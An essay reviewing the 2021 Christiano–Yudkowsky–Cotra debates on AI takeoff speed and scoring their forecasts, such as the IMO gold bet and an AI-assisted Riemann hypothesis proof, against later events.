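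By the second day Yudkowsky had accepted the basket "in broad principle", but doubted they could agree on terms. He worried in particular about what Christiano would count as a break. His argument with Christiano in November about EfficientZero, a system that had learned Atari games from about two hours of play, suggests he had reason to worry. Yudkowsky thought that, if the reported results were right, EfficientZero flatly contradicted Christiano's view. One outside estimate was that the earlier system needed about four times as much play to do as well. Christiano replied that few people had worked on the problem and that the two previous years had probably brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising.

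Christiano added that Yudkowsky could not win much by citing single events to which Christiano would have given, say, a 10 percent chance. Yudkowsky would have to give such events a higher probability in advance and accept the losses when they didn't happen, which is what Cotra's basket was meant to have him do.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to her bet on the size-to-performance trend on 24 September, after she had left the conversation. Christiano and colleagues had been looking for jumps that would surprise one side, and Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on computation. By his reading of the original paper, the transformer had easily exceeded that in machine translation, with a gain of about a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and counted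 against his view, but he expected no more gains that large in crowded fields, whereas Yudkowsky did. Despite this disagreement, they never agreed on a field, a date or odds for a bet. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would publish the data needed to settle such a bet for expensive models.

Yudkowsky also said it wasn't right for him to spend his effort on learning to beat superforecasters just to prove a point. He preferred to talk loosely about the next three years and have somebody review the conversation afterwards. Cotra suggested a spreadsheet because she found Discord transcripts "pretty annoying to read". Yudkowsky thought it would be too much work and would never happen.

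### Through the human range

Yudkowsky did offer one general prediction. He expected AI to take less and less time to go from first performing a narrow task competently to surpassing the best humans at it, as he thought had happened from chess to Go. Christiano was delighted and asked him to name a field. He proposed measuring how long AI takes to get from the level of an ordinary human to that of a very good one, such as from a $50,000-a-year engineer to a $500,000-a-year one, or from the median high-school student to a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

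Christiano pointed out that computers had taken decades to get from strong amateur to world champion in both chess and Go. He expected the new cases to take years. So the two men would disagree about the prediction only if they named numbers, and Yudkowsky said, "I don't think I know numbers."

Progress in mathematics later fitted the prediction. When researchers published the MATH benchmark in 2021, they reported that a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent. AI passed this level in 2022 and won gold at the Olympiad three years later. This progress was far quicker than in chess or Go, but Christiano could also claim it as support for his view, because it took years rather than decades.

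### AlphaGo and the claimed track record

Yudkowsky's standard example of a surprise was AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He remembered superforecasters giving it a 20 percent chance of winning. He had not disagreed at the time, though he grew nervous in the last days before the match and told a friend to buy out of a bet.

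Readers of the transcript checked the figure. On the day before the match, the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65 and 64 percent chance of winning, respectively. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. Unless Yudkowsky was remembering another source, the forecasters had favoured the winner. However, they already knew that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, which DeepMind had announced in January. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate.

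Go programs did improve much faster than their earlier trend, and Christiano tried to estimate how much faster. They had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. DeepMind rated AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to sixteen years of ordinary progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and generous scoring, Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed this to how few people had worked on Go before, an explanation Yudkowsky thought was easy to give afterwards.

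Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept telling him that reality surprises people like Christiano, but wouldn't name anything that would surprise him next. Christiano argued that if their methods agreed on every question before the end of days, neither could have the better record. Cotra gave this a thumbs-up. Yudkowsky then softened his claim, saying only that Christiano's style of thought seemed to do badly when he, Yudkowsky, tried to use it. Christiano was right. A forecaster may honestly have nothing to bet on, but then he can't claim that events have proved his rival's method wrong.

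### MATH and the Olympiad

Yudkowsky would probably have won a bet on the MATH benchmark. In 2021 the best model solved about 7 percent of its problems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the benchmark, calculated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent if scores kept improving with size at the existing rate. That August, professional forecasters working for the researcher Jacob Steinhardt predicted a best score of about 13 percent by mid-2022 and just over 50 percent by 2025. Google's Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, reached 50 percent in June 2022.

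Minerva was the kind of break that Cotra had specified. Google took an existing model that scored about 9 percent, trained it further on mathematical and scientific text, and had it choose the most common of many answers, all without enlarging the network. Christiano might have done better than the forecasters, because he planned to allow for scores on hard problems staying flat and then rising, but he never gave a number. Better training text and a vote among answers are also far from the deep new insight that Yudkowsky expected AGI to need.

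In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally agreed on a bet, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six problems over two days. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold within its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16. Christiano separately gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under his definition was usually the sixth.

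In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). The problem that neither model solved was much harder than the others. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of AI having this ability by the end of 2025. In a discussion of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said he hoped the question would be settled using an AI built before the contest, since that was what he had been predicting. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

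By the agreed scoring, Yudkowsky won one bit of credit, enough to move an observer from even odds to two to one in his favour. Without a gold, Christiano would have won about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had written that a gold might raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. But he thought the bet provided little evidence about extending trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extend and had attracted little investment. He and Yudkowsky had looked for bets relevant to those questions and found none.

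Epoch AI also thought the result showed little about AI's progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. This is a fair point about the summer of 2025, but it doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's win, because in 2021 both men had doubted that AI would be solving enough problems of that kind by then, and Christiano had doubted it somewhat more.

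## The observations named, from GPT-5 to the Riemann hypothesis

Near the end of the long session on 21 September, Cotra asked about models that did not exist yet. She wanted "something that GPT-5 or 4 shouldn't be able to do" on Yudkowsky's view but that Christiano would expect them to do. Neither man named a task, and they instead discussed what GPT-3 lacked and what would supply it.

Christiano didn't feel that GPT-3 was missing a "core of generality". He expected its successors to improve smoothly until they reached a human-level intelligence that could FOOM. He thought even GPT-5 would FOOM if somebody asked it to, though it would take a long time. GPT-3 didn't seem to understand what was going on, but he expected this problem to fade until the model resembled a rather dumb person. He thought adding layers would be enough, perhaps with a change to the training objective, since a model's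 score for predicting the next word was too noisy a signal.

Yudkowsky also expected the incomprehension to fade before the end, but only after a big architectural innovation. He said GPT-5 would "start-to-awaken" only if a change let it do a different kind of thing, more different than GPT-3 was from GPT-1. Three days later he guessed that AGI needed at least one more big insight, and maybe two to four.

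Cotra tried again the next day. She took Yudkowsky to be saying, among other things, that people wouldn't find GPT-4 more coherent than GPT-3. He neither accepted nor rejected this. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was plainly more coherent. But it would be unfair to count the forecast against Yudkowsky, because it was Cotra's interpretation of his view.

### Five candidate changes

Yudkowsky offered to classify five architectural innovations as small or large if Christiano named them. Christiano listed four and then asked about a fifth, mixture of experts, which researchers were already using.

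| Christiano's candidate | What it would do | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Database lookup in place of attention, the part of a transformer that picks out relevant earlier words | Let the model draw on much longer texts | Borderline: no great matter if the text is three times longer, big if it is a hundred times longer |
| Layers that solve an optimisation problem or simulate a differential equation | Fit a whole calculation into one step of the network | Big |
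| A "universal" version of Transformer-XL, an existing design | Carry results over from one stretch of text to the next, with the same weights in every layer | Not large compared with Transformer-XL, which was itself a large change with a small effect |
| Random internal choices trained by reinforcement | Let the network learn which choices earn a reward | Sounds large, though he wasn't sure he was picturing it correctly |
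| Mixture of experts | Use only part of the network for each word | Tempted to call it small, because he thought it did the same thing as before |

Christiano noticed that, on these ratings, big changes were already arriving more than once a year, so GPT-5 would almost certainly contain one whichever man was right. Yudkowsky answered that it isn't hard to find a big change to try, but much harder to find one that works. He said that big changes mostly bring minor improvements, and that this is why "dinosaurs didn't foom".

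His categories were also hard for others to apply. On 21 September he called the transformer an architectural innovation, unlike the small changes between GPT-2 and GPT-3 to normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a workable range. On 24 September Christiano asked whether the transformer was a big insight, and Yudkowsky said no. His example of a big insight was learning how to train deep networks without their internal signals growing too large or shrinking to almost nothing. Christiano thought that was a collection of small insights from different places.

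Yudkowsky was vague because he did not want anyone to build AGI, so he did not want to tell people which ideas looked to him like real progress towards it. That is a respectable reason, but it means nobody else can score the prediction. He also conceded that GPT-5 might get its new ability from some "weird trick" that worked better than he expected, and that all this was hard to bet on.

Christiano then suggested asking how much the changes help. They might merely keep models on the old trend, cut the computation needed by a factor of ten or a hundred, or produce models that scale much better. He thought this was the most fundamental difference between them.

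### Four times the computation

Christiano said he would be surprised by an innovation worth more than a fourfold increase in computation, and he meant that threshold to fall as the field grew. By an innovation he meant something that took little work compared with all the work already done on the problem. DeepMind's success in predicting how proteins fold therefore counted against him only a little, since few people had seriously competed with DeepMind. In machine translation, a more crowded field that he said he knew very little about, he guessed that the largest such gain was already below tenfold. He expected it to be below twofold for the tasks that transform the world.

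Yudkowsky tested the threshold on an imaginary case in which DeepMind releases a translation program in 2023 that is about as good as a human, and its published graph shows it matching the previous best with a twelfth of the training computation. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's translation was by then, whether the market was large compared with the research cost, and whether anyone else had been working on the same measure. He did accept a simpler version, that it would be "a significant strike against Paul" if DeepMind beat Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, by a factor of ten on translation within a year.

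The transformer's gains in translation had already exceeded Christiano's threshold, but his figures for those gains are questionable. A reader who recalculated them from the original paper got results ranging from no gain to more than 300-fold, depending on the method. Every method gave vastly different results for German and French.

Another reader objected to expressing the advantage of transformers as a single multiple. The older recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, seemed to flounder beyond about 100 million parameters, whereas transformers kept improving, so the advantage would depend on the size of the model. Christiano replied that there would be no hard takeoff if the old method floundered only at the scale where people were already doing AGI research. He agreed that there would be one if it floundered at, say, a hundred-thousandth of the computation researchers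 were using and the new method was more than ten times as efficient. He did not think transformers were a good example of that.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues later tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained recurrent networks and transformers at several scales and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the computation used. They attributed most of the efficiency gains they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the switch from recurrent networks to transformers. The benefits of many other innovations they examined showed little sign of growing with scale. One idea therefore accounted for much of the progress in those years, as Yudkowsky would expect. But the idea dates from 2017, and its advantage became enormous only because companies kept buying more computation, as Christiano would expect.

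### From GPT-4 to GPT-6

OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next word and then adjusted using human feedback. It withheld the model's size and architectural details, and it has disclosed little more about GPT-5 or GPT-6, so outsiders cannot tell whether either contains the major architectural difference that Yudkowsky predicted.

Published designs give some idea of what changed elsewhere. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In an experimental version, this training raised the score on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 percent without changing the network's architecture. The following month, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, scored 36.7 percent on the same competition, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to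 reason, scored 87.3 percent.

This looks like a gain well beyond fourfold, at least in mathematics. However, reasoning models also use far more computation on each answer, and Christiano counted only training computation in his threshold. The work was also probably not small compared with earlier efforts, since some of the best-funded laboratories in the field did it.

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both cite reasoning models in support of what they said. Christiano had allowed for a changed training objective, and rewarding correct answers is one. Yudkowsky had said that random choices trained by reinforcement sounded like a large change. Reasoning models come fairly close to that, because they sample their own chains of reasoning and learn from the results, although they make their choices in written text and not inside the layers.

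Two of the other candidates fared better than Yudkowsky's ratings might suggest. R1 is built on a mixture-of-experts network. GPT-3 could process about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, at once, and by April 2025 OpenAI was selling a model that could process a million, nearly 500 times as many and well past the hundredfold increase that Yudkowsky had called a game-changer. On a generous reading, he was right that GPT-3's successors would contain large changes. The evidence for one big missing idea is much weaker, because the improvement seems to have come from several changes combined with much more computation.

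Christiano's claim that GPT-5 would FOOM slowly remains untested, as he had expected of any system that slow.

### Turing tests

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Christiano said that, until the world economy had doubled within a four-year period, his view ruled out an AI that could pass a competently administered Turing test without being economically valuable. Cotra asked what "competently administered" meant, since casual chatbots already had a reasonable chance of fooling somebody for a few minutes. Christiano wanted a judge well above average at the task, who would try to distinguish the AI from a fairly smart human and repeat the test a few times to learn what worked.

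Yudkowsky pointed out that this would not distinguish their views, because he did not expect an AI to pass the full test before the end of days either.

Christiano also proposed an easier test, in which someone talks to the AI for an hour to see whether it is as smart as a human, without trying to find out whether it is human. Yudkowsky thought "GPT-6 or its kin" might pass. He expected such a model to have at least one major architectural difference from GPT-3, and to pass "by fooling the humans more than by being smart".

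In the best-known experiment, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen gave judges five minutes to exchange messages with a person and a model at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Five minutes with an untrained judge is close to what Cotra had worried about. The result doesn't show how the model would do in the harder test, against a skilled judge who had practised.

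The second half of Yudkowsky's forecast about the easier test now looks wrong. It is hard to describe a model of that generation as fooling people when, by late 2026, one had helped to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

### Spending, wages and economic value

Christiano asked what Yudkowsky would think of Google investing $100 billion in training one model, with far larger spending across the industry. They hid their estimates behind spoiler tags to avoid influencing each other, and Yudkowsky asked Cotra to read them all and tell him when he could look. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised if more were invested in AGI than in a single chip factory. Christiano considered $100 billion only slightly high for one model. He put the whole project of building transformative AI, including chip manufacturing and data centres, at around $10 trillion, but only after seeing Yudkowsky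 guess that figure.

Yudkowsky then said that once spending on one AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should weakly begin to think the world looked like the one Christiano described. His own view did not rule out $10 trillion, but he thought Christiano's predicted it perhaps twenty times more strongly. The next day he added that salaries of $20 million a year for ordinary, fairly good programmers would also be evidence for Christiano's view. Cotra had used the same figure in one of the questions he left unanswered on 21 September.

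The first threshold has probably been crossed. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres, which is ten times Yudkowsky's lower figure and a twentieth of his higher one. But he had restated the lower figure as money invested in a single model, and companies use the same data centres for research, training and serving customers, so it is hard to establish how much of the spending goes to any one model. The wage sign has not come close to appearing. Press reports in 2025 described Meta offering a few star researchers packages worth more than $100 million, but ordinary programmers earn nowhere near $20 million.

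Yudkowsky complained that these observations could support Christiano's view but not his own. Christiano had said he would take it as evidence for Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very smart but added little value, if it could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it stayed small, or if AI as a whole grew slowly. He said all of these would be hard to measure.

Investment in AI has become large, and AI has grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together reached annualised revenue of about $30.5 billion in 2025, more than Cotra had forecast, but that is only about 0.03 percent of world output. One could fairly call AI a commercial success and still find almost no effect on world growth.

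### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 22 September 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine might prove it before rapid economic growth began. He thought such a proof had no place in Christiano's account of takeoff because it would make little money, but that it was as relevant to his own account as any measure of output. He imagined a stunning proof persuading Jeff Bezos to put $50 billion into a successor model, which then ended the world.

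He did not demand a bet, saying that the problem might suit existing methods unusually well even if great algorithmic gaps still separated them from AGI. He also hoped it would, because he could then say "SEE!" while there was still a year or two left.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about ten years. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90 percent, but Yudkowsky said it wasn't. Yudkowsky was confident that such growth would not come before the end of the world, but he was not confident that a proof would come before then either. He put the chance of a proof before the end at maybe 65 percent if AGI was relatively far off, and 40 percent if it was only about five years away, since people would have less time to get around to producing one. He also worried that growth might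 reach 7 percent without much help from AI, and wanted a good forecaster to estimate the chance of that before he bet even at 80 percent.

On 24 September Christiano played down the test. He expected formal mathematics to come somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do, or a bit earlier, and growth of 7 percent to come close enough to the end to leave "plenty of time for RH first".

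On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", the company's AI model, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, rather than an ordinary paper, because a written version took up more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

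The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separate programs checked the proof itself.

It is less clear whether this was an "automated" proof. Alpöge chose the direction of the work, which began in an easier setting and then moved to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Claude made an important suggestion near the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI had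 released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had said how much human help was allowed. It seems more natural to count the proof, given how much of the work Claude did, though a strict judge could still call the question open.

The order of events is easier to establish. The International Monetary Fund put world growth in 2025 at a little over 3 percent, so sustained growth of 7 percent cannot have occurred before November 2026.

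Yudkowsky gains a little from this. The world has lasted longer than the five years in his shorter case, so 65 percent is probably the fairer figure to judge him by. If it approximates his probability that the proof would come before the growth, the outcome favours him over Christiano by about two to one, roughly as much as the Olympiad bet did. With his 40 percent figure, the ratio is only 1.2 to one. Christiano's later remarks also suggest that he would have settled on a figure higher than one in three after more thought.

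How the proof came about looks more like what Christiano predicted. It came from a well-funded company in a large industry, and from a person and an AI working together. He had expected such teams to outperform AI alone for some time.

Yudkowsky now attaches more importance to the result than he did in 2021. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling it the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compared the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that might soon get there. His new view may be right, but it fits poorly with his earlier suspicion that the problem might fall to methods still far from AGI.

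He also noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In 2021, Cotra had asked him where he would strongly disagree with forecasters before the end of days. The Riemann hypothesis would have been a good answer, but he had never said when he expected a proof, so he can't claim to have beaten the forecasters.
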